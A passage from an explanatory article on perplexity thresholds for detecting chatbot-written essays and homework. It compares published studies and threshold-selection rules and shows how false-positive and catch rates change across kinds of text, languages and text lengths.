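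Hao and Fauss's ROC curve is almost perfect, which means that the tails of the perplexity distributions for human and chatbot essays hardly overlapped in their sample. But a school or testing organisation that wants a false positive rate below 1 per cent would use only the leftmost hundredth of the plot. In this study, that hundredth represents 20 human essays, too few to read accurately from a printed curve.

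### Homework answers from 32 courses

The ETS essays answer two questions from one test. The homework that Vasilatos and colleagues used to build HowkGPT is much more varied. Ibrahim and colleagues had assembled it from 32 courses at New York University Abu Dhabi, ranging from data structures and civil engineering materials to public policy and biopsychology. Teachers supplied ten questions per course, and each question has three randomly chosen student answers and three ChatGPT answers from separate sessions, for a total of 960 answers of each kind.

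Most of ChatGPT's answers had low perplexities. The student answers were spread more evenly, and most were above about 15 to 20. Some answers scored well over 100, and Vasilatos and colleagues left them out of the plots for clarity. The pattern resembles the one in the ETS study, but here a sizeable minority of student answers fell in the same range as most of ChatGPT's.

Vasilatos and colleagues looked for the source of these low student scores by removing different types of answer. Removing texts of 250 characters or fewer slightly reduced the number of student answers around a perplexity of 15. Removing questions that involved mathematics or code had a much larger effect, eliminating many of the student answers below 20 and a smaller number of ChatGPT's. Solutions to such problems follow common patterns, so two people who solve a problem correctly may write nearly the same thing.

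At the other end, students' answers about their own opinions and thoughts had high perplexities. Vasilatos and colleagues explain this by saying that language models cannot express opinions or feelings. A simpler explanation is that a student's own experience is hard to predict from the preceding words. A chatbot can produce an opinion when asked, but the text may still be predictable.

This sample also has weaknesses. Vasilatos and colleagues do not report when the students wrote their answers or whether the answers were matched by length. In their example about cyber-threats, the student's answer is more than three times as long as ChatGPT's. This difference probably makes the two harder to tell apart, because greater length tends to lower the perplexity of the student's answer.

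### A later comparison with GRE essays

Zhong and colleagues also plotted the perplexity of whole essays. They had ten language models write 100 essays on each of two published GRE questions, asking for about 500 words. For comparison, they drew 100 human essays per question from the 2021 GRE. This human sample is smaller than the ETS one, but its essays are more certain to be human because they were written before ChatGPT existed.

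| Study | Human texts | Chatbot texts | Questions | Date of human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and Fauss | 2,000 | 400, by ChatGPT | 2 | Not stated |
| Vasilatos and colleagues | 960 | 960, by ChatGPT | 320 | Not stated |
| Zhong and colleagues | 200 | 2,000, by ten models | 2 | 2021 |

The human essays had much higher perplexities than the machine essays, although essays from the newest models scored slightly higher than those from older ones. This comparison supports the ETS result and covers other writers and more models. It does not give an error rate for a single threshold, because Zhong and colleagues showed the distributions only as a box plot and tested detection with trained classifiers.

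The temperature setting probably helped to separate the human and chatbot essays. Zhong and colleagues set it to 0.4 for every model except Google's Bard, which did not offer the option. They chose 0.4 because early versions of ChatGPT's website had used it as the default. At a higher temperature, the same models might have produced essays with higher perplexities.

### What the ETS design leaves untested

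Hao and Fauss knew which essays were ChatGPT's when they looked for a threshold, and they do not report testing a fixed threshold on new essays. *ChatGPT or Human* (2023) describes how to run such a test for a GPT-2 threshold on short texts, by splitting the sample in two, choosing the threshold on one part and measuring its errors on the other. A threshold chosen on Hao and Fauss's 2,400 essays would probably do almost as well on new essays about the same two questions, because only one number is fitted to so many essays.

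A new essay question is a greater risk. If its subject raised the perplexity of every essay, human and chatbot, by 10 points, the ROC curve would stay the same because the order of the essays would not change. But the old threshold would be 10 points too low and might miss most of the chatbot essays. If the new subject lowered every score instead, the old threshold would flag more human essays. Two questions are too few to show how large such shifts usually are.

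The test conditions may also have helped the detector. People writing under a time limit make mistakes that they would correct at home with a spelling checker and more time to revise. Take-home essays may therefore have lower perplexities, closer to those of the chatbot essays. The study did not examine this, since all its human essays came from a test.

The study covers only one chatbot, and Hao and Fauss do not give its version. They consulted several of their web sources in February 2023, so it was probably an early version.

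Hao and Fauss also did not test essays that people had edited. When ChatGPT is asked to add typos, its arguments and most of its phrasing stay the same, while a student may rewrite sentences, add examples or combine the text with a draft. They accept that enough editing would defeat any detector of this kind. Their study also did not include human drafts that a chatbot had improved. In *AI vs. Human* (2023), scientific abstracts that people wrote and GPT-3 polished had perplexities similar to those of purely human abstracts, so a threshold would be unlikely to distinguish them.

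## Choosing the threshold

A low threshold protects human writers but misses more chatbot essays, and a high one does the opposite. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many missed chatbot essays are as bad as one false accusation. Researchers mostly use one of four rules, each of which implies an answer even if nobody states it. They set the threshold where the gap between the true and false positive rates is largest, where F1 is highest, where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, or as high as a fixed cap on false positives allows.

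### An invented example

Suppose the loss, or log-perplexity, follows a bell curve in each group of essays. In this invented example, human essays have a mean loss of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while chatbot essays have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. These means correspond to typical perplexities of about 30 and 13.5. The chatbot essays' scores are closer together, as in the ETS study.

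The difference in loss between a random human essay and a random chatbot essay then also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0.8. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(0.8 / √(0.3² + 0.15²)) = Φ(2.39) ≈ 0.99

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The four rules give these results:

| Rule | Threshold (perplexity) | False positive rate | True positive rate |
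|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 18.3 | 4.9% | 98% |
| Highest F1, chatbot wrote half the essays | 18.3 | 5.0% | 98% |
| Highest F1, chatbot wrote a tenth | 16.3 | 2.1% | 90% |
| Equal error rates | 17.6 | 3.8% | 96% |
| Cap of 5% on false positives | 18.3 | 5.0% | 98% |
| Cap of 1% | 14.9 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Cap of 0.1% | 11.9 | 0.1% | 20% |

One per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, so a 1 per cent cap puts the threshold at a loss of 3.4 − 2.33 × 0.3, or 2.70. That is 0.68 standard deviations above the chatbot's mean, so 75 per cent of the chatbot essays lie below it. A 5 per cent cap puts the threshold at 2.91, which is 2.04 standard deviations above the chatbot's mean, so 98 per cent of the chatbot essays lie below it.

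With the false positive rate capped at 1 per cent, the detector misses a quarter of the chatbot essays, even though its AUC is 0.99. The two capped thresholds differ by only 0.2 in loss, but the chatbot's scores are so close together that 23 per cent of its essays fall between them. The AUC barely reflects this because false positive rates below 1 per cent make up only a hundredth of the range it averages over. A detector that caught no chatbot essays at false positive rates below 1 per cent, and all of them above it, would still have an AUC of 0.99.

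Real scores can overlap much more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, fitted bell curves to GPT-2 scores of 200-token human passages from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews, and of passages by two open chatbots. The mean loss was 3.46 for the human passages (standard deviation 0.42) and 3.00 for the machine passages (standard deviation 0.46), which gives an AUC of about 0.77 under the formula above. With a 5 per cent cap, the detector would catch 31 per cent of the machine passages according to the fitted curves, and it caught 36 per cent in practice. These passages are shorter than most essays, but they show how much the invented result depends on the narrow spread assumed for the chatbot's scores.

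### The costs behind each rule

The gap between the true and false positive rates is known in medicine as Youden's index. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the index gives false positives and false negatives equal weight only if half the people tested have the disease, which corrects Youden's own description of it. The weights depend on the size of each group because each rate is a share of a different group. If a chatbot wrote 25 of 100 essays, one miss lowers the true positive rate by 1/25, while one false alarm raises the false positive rate by only 1/75. The index therefore counts one missed chatbot essay as equal to three false alarms. If the chatbot wrote only 10 of the 100, one miss counts as nine false alarms.

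Few schools would deliberately weigh the errors that way. Smits describes how it can make sense in screening for a rare disease, when a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor. The equivalent for an essay would be a flag that leads only to a second reading.

F1 leaves out the human essays that the detector correctly clears, so adding a thousand more of them to the test set would not change it. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 amounts to flagging an essay when the probability that it is chatbot-written is at least half of the best achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, that cut-off is never above 50 per cent, which means that a false alarm never counts as worse than a miss. In the invented example with equal numbers of human and chatbot essays, the best F1 is 0.965, so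 the rule flags any essay with a probability above about 48 per cent.

The F1 threshold also depends on which other essays are in the sample. When the chatbot's share in the example falls from a half to a tenth, the threshold falls from 18.3 to 16.3, although no essay's perplexity has changed. Lipton and colleagues also show that if a score carries no information, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1.

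The rule of equal error rates does not explicitly weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss, though it may sound fair because human and chatbot essays have the same chance of a wrong result. The weights it implies depend on the shapes of the two curves. In the invented example with equal numbers of human and chatbot essays, the rule is the right choice for someone who thinks one false alarm is as bad as two misses, but only because the human curve is twice as wide as the chatbot's. The equal error rate is more useful for comparing detectors. Hao and Fauss note that it is common in biometrics, and give rates of about 0.2 per cent for fingerprints and 0.01 per cent for iris scans.

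Under the fourth rule, a school sets the highest false positive rate it will accept, then chooses the threshold that catches the most chatbot essays without exceeding that rate. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend it when people cannot agree on how serious each error is, or when weighing one against the other would be morally unacceptable. Both conditions arguably apply to false accusations of cheating.

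A cap on false alarms still implies a trade-off between false accusations and misses. Near the 1 per cent threshold in the invented example, allowing one more false alarm would catch about 24 more chatbot essays, if there were equal numbers of each kind. Someone who chooses that cap therefore treats a false accusation as about 24 times as bad as a miss. With the 5 per cent cap, the ratio is about one to one. A school that thinks 24 is too high or too low can change the cap, which is easier than adjusting a rule that doesn't show how it weighs the two errors.

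### HowkGPT's thresholds

Vasilatos and colleagues chose thresholds for HowkGPT in two ways, which they call the AUC and F1 methods. After they removed questions involving mathematics or code, the AUC method gave a perplexity threshold of 19 and the F1 method gave 22.5.

Their "AUC" differs from the usual one, which describes all thresholds together. They calculated a separate area for each candidate threshold by plotting its false and true positive rates as a single point and joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot. The area under these two lines consists of a triangle on the left and a trapezium on the right:

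FPR × TPR / 2 + (1 − FPR)(1 + TPR) / 2 = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

The area is therefore largest at the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates, so the AUC method chooses the same threshold as the largest-gap rule. If the sample contains equal numbers of human and chatbot texts, the area is also the share of texts the detector classifies correctly. In the invented example, the best single threshold has an area of 0.965, while the full curve has an AUC of 0.991.

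Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same result and warns against using it as an AUC. The detector has only one operating point at a single threshold, but the straight lines joining that point to the corners suggest that others are available. The value also depends on how the software treats ties. In Muschelli's example of 169 cases, most programs report 0.604, but a definition that gives no credit for ties yields 0.364, and two commands in the same statistics package disagree.

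In a balanced sample, the largest-gap rule gives false alarms and misses equal weight, while F1 gives false alarms slightly less weight than misses, so the F1 threshold should be at least as high. HowkGPT's data are balanced, and the published thresholds mostly fit this prediction. Vasilatos and colleagues instead attribute the higher F1 threshold to F1's tendency to avoid both kinds of error, but the difference in weighting is a better explanation.

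Those thresholds cover ten categories of question. The teachers had assigned each question to one of four types of knowledge: factual, conceptual, procedural, or metacognitive, which concerns the student's own thinking. They also labelled it with one or more of six mental tasks, such as "remember", "analyse" and "create". Vasilatos and colleagues calculated thresholds for each category on five versions of the data: the full set, and versions without short answers, mathematics, code, or both mathematics and code. In 48 of the 50 combinations, the F1 threshold was at least as high as the largest-gap one. Some examples:

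| Category | Largest gap, all answers | F1, all answers | Largest gap, no mathematics or code | F1, no mathematics or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Conceptual | 22.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Procedural | 19.5 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| Analyse | 17.5 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Create | 15.5 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Across all categories and versions, the thresholds ranged from 14.5 to 31.5. The largest-gap rule gave the lowest threshold, for procedural questions without mathematics. The F1 threshold for the same answers was 22. For "create" questions, one rule's threshold was twice the other's on the same data. When two rules that weigh errors so similarly disagree this much, a wide range of thresholds probably performs about equally well, and the choice among them depends on a few answers.

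Vasilatos and colleagues chose the category thresholds on 90 per cent of the answers and measured accuracy on the other 10 per cent, or about 192 answers in the full data. Separate thresholds for each type of knowledge did not improve accuracy on conceptual or procedural questions, and improved it marginally on factual ones under F1 only. Accuracy on metacognitive questions reached 100 per cent.

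The results looked better after mathematics and code were filtered out. Under the largest-gap rule, the paper reports accuracy gains of 4.32 per cent for conceptual questions, 3.7 per cent for factual ones and 8.1 per cent for procedural ones. The F1 gains were the same except for procedural questions, where the gain was 9.74 per cent. However, these gains seem to be measured against the unfiltered data. After filtering, the two rules were equally accurate on procedural questions and overall, so their gains could differ only if the comparison was with accuracy before filtering. Some or all of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the hardest questions rather than using separate thresholds.

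The results for mental tasks varied more. With mathematics and code removed, accuracy under the largest-gap rule rose by 29.17 per cent for "create" and 28.3 per cent for "apply", but fell by 25.77 per cent for "analyse". Under F1, accuracy for "analyse" fell by 18.68 per cent.

Very small test sets could explain such swings. On the full data, the two rules differed in accuracy by 4.55 percentage points for "remember", 5.26 for "analyse" and 5.88 for "create". These figures equal 1/22, 1/19 and 1/17, so each difference could be a single answer, if the test sets held 22, 19 and 17 answers. Even a perfect score on 19 answers would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 85 per cent.

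Medical researchers have studied this problem in depression screening questionnaires. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that the "optimal" cut-off often varies by chance between small samples from the same population. Many researchers had taken such differences as a sign that groups of patients needed different cut-offs. HowkGPT's category thresholds may reflect real differences between questions, but these test sets are too small to tell.

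### Whether a threshold is supervised learning

Though Hao and Fauss's detector has no classifier to train, labelled essays determine its perplexity threshold. They explain that one can find where to set the threshold because "we know which essay is from ChatGPT". In the same chapter, they write that the detector "does not involve any supervised machine learning", in which a program learns from examples that carry the right answer.

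*Ghostbuster* (Verma, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) introduces a trained detector and compares it with several others, including one that uses only perplexity under an early GPT-3 model. This last detector, the paper's "simplest supervised baseline", is a linear classifier that learns a single number, the threshold, from its training set.

Researchers still disagree, mostly over terminology, about whether a detector counts as training-free if its threshold is set with labelled data. *DWT-Fusion* (2026) calls its detector training-free because it uses labelled data only to set the threshold and to determine whether high or low scores indicate a chatbot. Fraser and colleagues suggest that the label "zero-shot" stuck because researchers usually report the AUC, which requires no threshold. A user could avoid collecting essays by taking a threshold from a published study, but Fraser and colleagues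 point out that the detector would then resemble a pre-trained classifier with one feature.

To make their comparison fairer, Verma and colleagues used labels to set the cut-offs for two detectors that they class as unsupervised. They chose the cut-offs so that the share of texts flagged matched the true share of chatbot texts in the test set, a share that a teacher would not know.

The number of values fitted to labelled essays matters more than what the method is called. A large classifier can fit millions of parameters to its training essays and may pick up accidental features of them. A threshold is one number, so it is unlikely to fit the sample's accidental features closely. Like any trained detector, it can still be wrong for other essays if the sample is unrepresentative.

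### Setting a cap from human essays

A cap on false positives needs fewer labelled essays than the other rules because it can be set using human essays alone. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives a recipe. For perplexity, the user scores the human essays, sorts them from lowest to highest, multiplies the number of essays by the cap, and rounds down. With 2,000 essays and a 1 per cent cap, this gives 20, so the threshold is the 21st lowest score and the detector flags the 20 essays below it. Chatbot essays are needed only to measure how many of them the threshold catches.

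This method does not require the scores to follow a bell curve. Fitting a curve to a small sample and reading off the lowest 1 per cent relies on the curve being right in the tail, where there are few essays to check it against. Janga and Zhan found that a bell curve described GPT-2's losses fairly well. For Binoculars, it fitted poorly in the tails, and a threshold intended to flag 5 per cent of human texts flagged only 1.1 to 3.2 per cent. With that error, the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more chatbot texts. A tail with a different shape could produce the opposite error.

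Counting has its own difficulty, which is that 1 per cent of a small sample is very few essays. Janga and Zhan simulated the choice of a 1 per cent threshold 200 times for each of several sample sizes and calculated the true false positive rate each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results fell within these ranges:

| Human texts used to set the threshold | True false positive rate |
|---|---|
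| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 200 | 0.09% to 2.40% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% |

The average false-positive rate was close to 1 per cent for every sample size, but a school sets its threshold only once. A school that used 100 essays to set it could wrongly flag nearly 4 per cent of human essays while believing the rate was 1 per cent. With real GPT-2 scores and a 5 per cent cap, the range narrowed similarly, from 1.87–9.77 per cent with 100 texts to 4.28–5.95 per cent with 1,500.

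*IdeaLens* (2026), which used 80,000 human documents, sets a threshold only where the human sample is large enough to produce at least 25 expected false positives. With the false positive rate capped at 1 per cent, that requires at least 2,500 human essays, 500 more than the ETS study had.

A school may also want to be confident that the true rate is below the cap, not just close to it. Tong and colleagues warn that matching the cap on the sample does not ensure this, because the true rate is then above the cap about half the time. To be 95 per cent sure, the school needs a sample of at least log(0.05) / log(1 − cap) human essays, which is 59 for a 5 per cent cap and 299 for a 1 per cent cap. With a 1 per cent cap and only 299 essays, the school has to set the threshold at the lowest human score, so that the detector flags none of them.

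A larger sample allows a less extreme threshold. With 2,000 human essays, by the same calculation, the detector may flag 12 of them instead of 20. In the invented example, this stricter limit would reduce the share of chatbot essays caught from 75 to a little over 60 per cent.

A threshold chosen to flag 20 of 2,000 human essays has a false positive rate of 1 per cent on those essays by design. Testing it therefore requires held-out essays, which are not used to choose the threshold or any other setting. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors for text about disasters, sets largest-gap and capped thresholds on one collection, applies them unchanged to another, and reports the resulting error rates separately from the ROC curve.

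Held-out essays also need to resemble the ones the detector will be used on. Tang and colleagues set thresholds for eight detectors to cap false positives at 5 per cent on the same 2,000 human texts. When they applied those thresholds to a different collection, the false positive rates ranged from 3.87 to 30.20 per cent. A sample of 2,000 should keep random error small, so the worst of these results must come mainly from differences between the two collections. A larger sample from the first collection would not have revealed those differences.

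## Testing the threshold on other kinds and lengths of text

A school that sets a threshold using exam essays may also want to use it for lab reports, short stories or half-page answers. This is risky because perplexity depends on the kind of text and its length as well as on who wrote it.

### Essays, news and stories

Verma and colleagues tested how well a perplexity threshold set on one kind of writing works on another. They collected 3,000 human-written texts, made up of 1,000 high-school and university essays from the website IvyPanda, 1,000 news articles by Reuters journalists, and 1,000 stories from a Reddit forum. ChatGPT then wrote a matching text of roughly the same length for each one. The median lengths were all between 455 and 559 words, so length explains little of the difference between the three kinds.

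They computed perplexity with davinci, an early GPT-3 model. In the "same kind" columns below, they set the threshold on one kind of text and tested it on other examples of that kind. In the "other kinds" columns, they set it on two kinds and tested it on the third. The figures are F1 scores:

| Detector | Essays, same kind | News, same kind | Stories, same kind | Essays, other kinds | News, other kinds | Stories, other kinds |
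|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 0.921 | 0.822 | 0.841 | 0.934 | 0.719 | 0.490 |
| DetectGPT | – | – | – | 0.673 | 0.566 | 0.482 |
| GPTZero (2023) | – | – | – | 0.839 | 0.915 | 0.931 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.974 | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.714 | 0.883 | 0.957 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 0.953 |

DetectGPT compares the likelihood of a text with that of slightly altered copies. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model, on their texts to turn it into a classifier. Their own classifier, Ghostbuster, combines word probabilities from several models. They did not train DetectGPT or GPTZero on these texts, so each has only one score for each kind of text.

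The perplexity threshold worked well on essays whether it was fitted to essays or to other kinds of text. It scored slightly higher when fitted to other kinds, but this is probably luck, since a threshold fitted to one set of essays is rarely the best one for the next set. It also did far better on essays than DetectGPT, which works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, but here GPT-2 XL scored text written by ChatGPT.

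More complex detectors can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The RoBERTa classifier scored 0.974 on essays when trained on essays, but only 0.714 when trained on news and stories, well below the simple threshold's score. On stories, RoBERTa did better than the threshold, scoring 0.957 to the threshold's 0.490.

### Why the threshold failed on stories

Half of the stories were ChatGPT's, so a detector that flagged every story would have had an F1 of 0.667. The threshold's score of 0.490 is lower than that, which shows what kind of mistake it made. With equal numbers of human and chatbot texts,

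F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A threshold that is much too high catches nearly every chatbot text, so its F1 stays near or above 0.667 even if it flags every human text too. A score of 0.490 therefore means that the threshold was too low and missed most of ChatGPT's stories. If it flagged no human stories at all, it caught about a third of ChatGPT's.

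An invented example shows how a threshold can carry over to essays but not to stories. Suppose these are the typical perplexities:

| Kind of text | Chatbot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| News | 8 | 16 |
| Essays | 10 | 22 |
| Stories | 16 | 32 |

A threshold set on news and stories might be near 16, which is too high for news and too low for stories. It would still separate essays well, because it falls between the figures for human and chatbot essays. A threshold set on news and essays might be 13, which would miss most chatbot stories. One set on essays and stories might be 19, which would flag more than half of the human news articles. Within each kind of text, human texts have about twice the perplexity of chatbot texts, so these errors come only from where the threshold is set.

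The results of He, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *MGTBench*, fit this pattern. They scored the same human texts, and ChatGPT's versions of them, with GPT-2 Medium, using log-likelihood in place of perplexity. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Threshold set on | Essays | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind | 0.968 | 0.926 | 0.841 |
| News | 0.938 | – | 0.335 |
| Stories | 0.907 | 0.779 | – |

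By the formula above, an F1 of 0.335 means that the news threshold caught only about a fifth of ChatGPT's stories if it flagged no human ones. The threshold for stories must be higher, so its errors on news should mostly be human articles flagged as ChatGPT's. If it caught every ChatGPT article, an F1 of 0.779 would mean that it also flagged 57 per cent of the human ones. This kind of error is more harmful for a school, which could falsely accuse many students if it applied a threshold set on creative writing to more formulaic work.

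A small sample of the right kind of text can be enough to set a threshold with a good F1. On essays by the chatbot ChatGLM, He and colleagues got an F1 of 0.967 after setting the threshold on only ten texts, compared with 0.970 using the full training set. They suggest that the threshold set on news transferred worst because the news articles came from only 50 journalists and covered a narrow range of writing.

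Comparing the two studies also supports using a small, old reference model. GPT-2 Medium beat davinci on essays (0.968 against 0.921) and news (0.926 against 0.822), and tied with it on stories. Each study made its own split of the texts into training and test sets, so small differences mean little, but the gap on news is large.

### Catch rates at a low false positive rate

An F1 score does not show how many chatbot texts a detector catches when false alarms have to be rare. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* reports this detection rate for plain likelihood on the same collection of essays. For whole essays by a version of ChatGPT, the AUC was 0.991, but a threshold with a 1 per cent false positive rate caught only 73.6 per cent of them. The average detection rate over six chatbots was 52.4 per cent.

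These catch rates are uncertain because each test set held only about 450 human essays. A 1 per cent false positive rate therefore allows only four or five false alarms, and one unusually predictable human essay can move the threshold a long way. The 73.6 per cent figure has a spread of about 15 points across five random splits of the data.

The same study also tested DetectRL, a collection of scientific abstracts, news, stories and restaurant and shop reviews. The results were much worse:

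| Collection | Average AUC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate, average | Caught at a 1% false positive rate, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.962 | 52.4% | 73.6% |
| DetectRL | 0.648 | 19.0% | 10.2% |

The averages cover different sets of chatbots, but both ChatGPT figures are for GPT-3.5-turbo. Mixing several kinds of text probably explains part of the drop. A single threshold has to be below the perplexities of nearly all the human texts, and the lowest of these come mainly from the most predictable kind of text. Most chatbot texts of the less predictable kinds then go undetected. Separate thresholds for each kind would avoid this, but each would need its own sample of human texts.

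Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, also found that perplexity worked better on essays than on stories. With Falcon-7B as the reference model, the AUC was 0.868 on student essays, 0.850 on introductions to scientific papers and 0.811 on stories. For all kinds of text combined, it was 0.799, and a threshold with a 5 per cent false positive rate caught 33 per cent of the chatbot texts. These figures do not come from a simple comparison of human and chatbot writing, because the texts that the detector was supposed to leave unflagged included human drafts polished by a language model and chatbot texts rewritten to sound more human.

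Answers to questions are harder to classify than the essays in the ETS study. In Baidya and colleagues' data, the best cut-off for GPT-2 Small perplexity classified only 88 per cent of texts correctly when the chatbot was ChatGPT, and 84 per cent when it was Mistral-7B.

A threshold's false positive rate can change even between two collections of the same kind of text. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) set detectors to a 1 per cent false positive rate on peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On reviews from NeurIPS, another conference in the field, the rate was 10.6 per cent for a detector based on GLTR's word ranks and 0.9 per cent for Binoculars. Word rank is closely related to perplexity, so a perplexity threshold could have the same problem.

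### Mathematics and program code

Mathematics and code have low perplexity in HowkGPT's data, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, because their rules leave little choice about what comes next. After a programmer opens a bracket, the program needs a closing one. A variable called "total" in one line is likely to be called "total" again in the next. In algebra, each line of a solution repeats most of the line above it, and GPT-2 predicts repeated text well.

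These predictable tokens also hide differences in the surrounding prose. Suppose a student and a chatbot each write 100 tokens of explanation and the same 200 tokens of code. GPT-2's average loss is 1.0 on the code, 3.0 on the student's explanation and 2.4 on the chatbot's:

| Writer | Perplexity of the explanation | Perplexity of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 20.1 | 5.3 |
| Chatbot | 11.0 | 4.3 |

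A threshold of 15 classifies both explanations correctly but flags both complete answers. Lowering it to 5 would separate the complete answers, but their losses differ by only 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the explanations, so ordinary variation between students could easily hide the difference. Scoring only the explanation would restore the larger difference, provided the explanation is long enough to give a stable score.

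### Other languages

A threshold chosen for English can fail badly in other languages. Keleş and Kutlu (2025), in *TurQUaz at GenAI Detection Task 1*, scored texts from an international detection competition with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The median perplexities were:

| Language | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19.29 | 9.71 |
| Chinese | 57.74 | 11.74 |
| Arabic | 21.08 | 15.29 |
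| Bulgarian | 14.40 | 10.09 |
| Indonesian | 13.04 | 7.07 |
| Urdu | 9.17 | 3.51 |
| German | 11.14 | 11.43 |
| Russian | 8.27 | 11.39 |

A threshold of 14.5 lies halfway between the median perplexities of the human and machine texts in English. It would flag more than half of the human texts in Bulgarian, Indonesian, Urdu, German and Russian, and miss more than half of the machine texts in Arabic.

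Chinese and Urdu would only need different thresholds, since the median perplexities of human and machine texts are far apart in both. In Russian, the machine texts tended to have higher perplexity than the human ones, so no threshold that labels low-perplexity text as machine-written would work well. In German, the medians were almost equal. The competition's texts came from different sources and models in different languages, so these differences may not be due to language alone.

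Part of the difference between languages probably comes from the tokenizer. Suppose a word has a probability of 1/100. If it is a single token, its perplexity is 100. If the tokenizer splits it into four pieces and the model can predict the last three with certainty from the first, its perplexity per token is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2. A language whose words split into many pieces can therefore have low perplexity even when its words are hard to predict.

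Keleş and Kutlu call perplexity a "suboptimal measure" for texts from many sources and languages. Reference models with up to 9 billion parameters did not separate the texts any better. Adding perplexity to a trained classifier that also used word frequencies raised its F1 from 0.973 to 0.974 on English validation texts and left it at 0.972 on multilingual texts.

### Why short texts are harder

Perplexity is computed from the average loss per token, and this average is less reliable over a few tokens than over many. If token losses are independent and have a standard deviation of 3, their average over N tokens has a standard deviation of 3/√N, which is 0.13 for 500 tokens and 0.60 for 25.

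The invented example used earlier to compare threshold rules shows what this does to a detector. Suppose its two bell curves describe essays of 500 tokens, and that shorter texts differ only in having noisier averages:

| Tokens | AUC | Chatbot texts caught at a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate if the threshold stays at 14.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.99 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 250 | 0.98 | 57% | 1.7% |
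| 100 | 0.94 | 33% | 4.1% |
| 25 | 0.81 | 11% | 14% |

The middle columns assume that the user resets the threshold for each length. With the old threshold, the detector would flag 14 per cent of 25-token human texts, because noise pushes more of them below it.

The high losses on a text's opening tokens have the opposite effect. They raise the perplexity of short texts, so a threshold set on full essays may flag too few of them. Which effect is stronger depends on the texts, so a detector for short answers needs a threshold set on texts of similar length.

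Hao and Fauss tested the effect of length by scoring essays sentence by sentence. Perplexity had separated the same essays almost perfectly when they were scored whole, but the scores for human and chatbot text overlapped more for single sentences, and the ROC curve was worse. They point out that in the extreme case of a single word, nobody could tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

They then scored 200 human and 200 ChatGPT essays using only the first 10 words of each, then the first 20, and so on up to 400. The two groups were generally difficult to separate below 100 words. They offer this length as a rough guide, based on a plot of the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each length. The plot does not give error rates, so it does not establish that flags are safe above 100 words.

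Other tests suggest a somewhat higher minimum. He et al. set thresholds on full essays, applied them to shortened ones, and found that 200 words were usually enough for nearly the best result. On essays by Claude, for example, log-likelihood had an F1 of 0.800 with 200 words and 0.834 with the full text. On ChatGLM's essays, a related score based on the model's uncertainty about each next word had an F1 of 0.150 at 10 words and 0.809 at 200. An F1 as low as 0.150 means that the detector missed most of the machine texts, which would happen if their openings scored above a threshold set on full essays.

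Single sentences are even harder to classify. In *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, the AUC for ChatGPT's essays fell from 0.991 for whole essays to 0.759 for sentences, and the share caught at a 1 per cent false positive rate fell from 73.6 to 5.5 per cent. A perplexity threshold is therefore a poor way to find which sentences of an essay came from a chatbot, even if it works on the whole essay.

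The same paper proves that, if the sentences of a text were independent, even a small difference between human and machine sentences would allow nearly perfect detection in a long enough text. The proof concerns the best possible detector, and a perplexity threshold may be worse. Sentences by one writer are also not independent, since someone who writes predictably in one paragraph probably does so in the next. In the invented example, the AUC would never rise above 0.998 however long the essays were, because longer essays reduce the noise in each writer's score but not the differences in style between writers.

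The detector's accuracy may also depend on which part of an essay it scores. Verma and colleagues plotted the average loss at each position in their texts and found that the gap between human and ChatGPT writing grew towards the end. The first 100 words may therefore be less informative than 100 words from later in the essay, if the detector uses the earlier text as context. Scoring a later paragraph on its own would lose that advantage.

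Homework answers are often too short for a perplexity threshold to be useful. Vasilatos and colleagues say that very brief answers do not give the model enough context for a meaningful score. Their filter for short answers had a limit of 250 characters, or about 40 English words, so answers well below the 100-word guide could still get through.

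## Checking which human writers are wrongly flagged

A false positive rate is an average over everyone in the comparison sample, so the rate for some writers can be much higher. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of all human essays at a university where a tenth of the students speak English as a second language. If every false positive is an essay by one of those students, their rate is 10 per cent. If they make up only a fiftieth of the students, it could be as high as 50 per cent.

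### Seven detectors and 91 TOEFL essays

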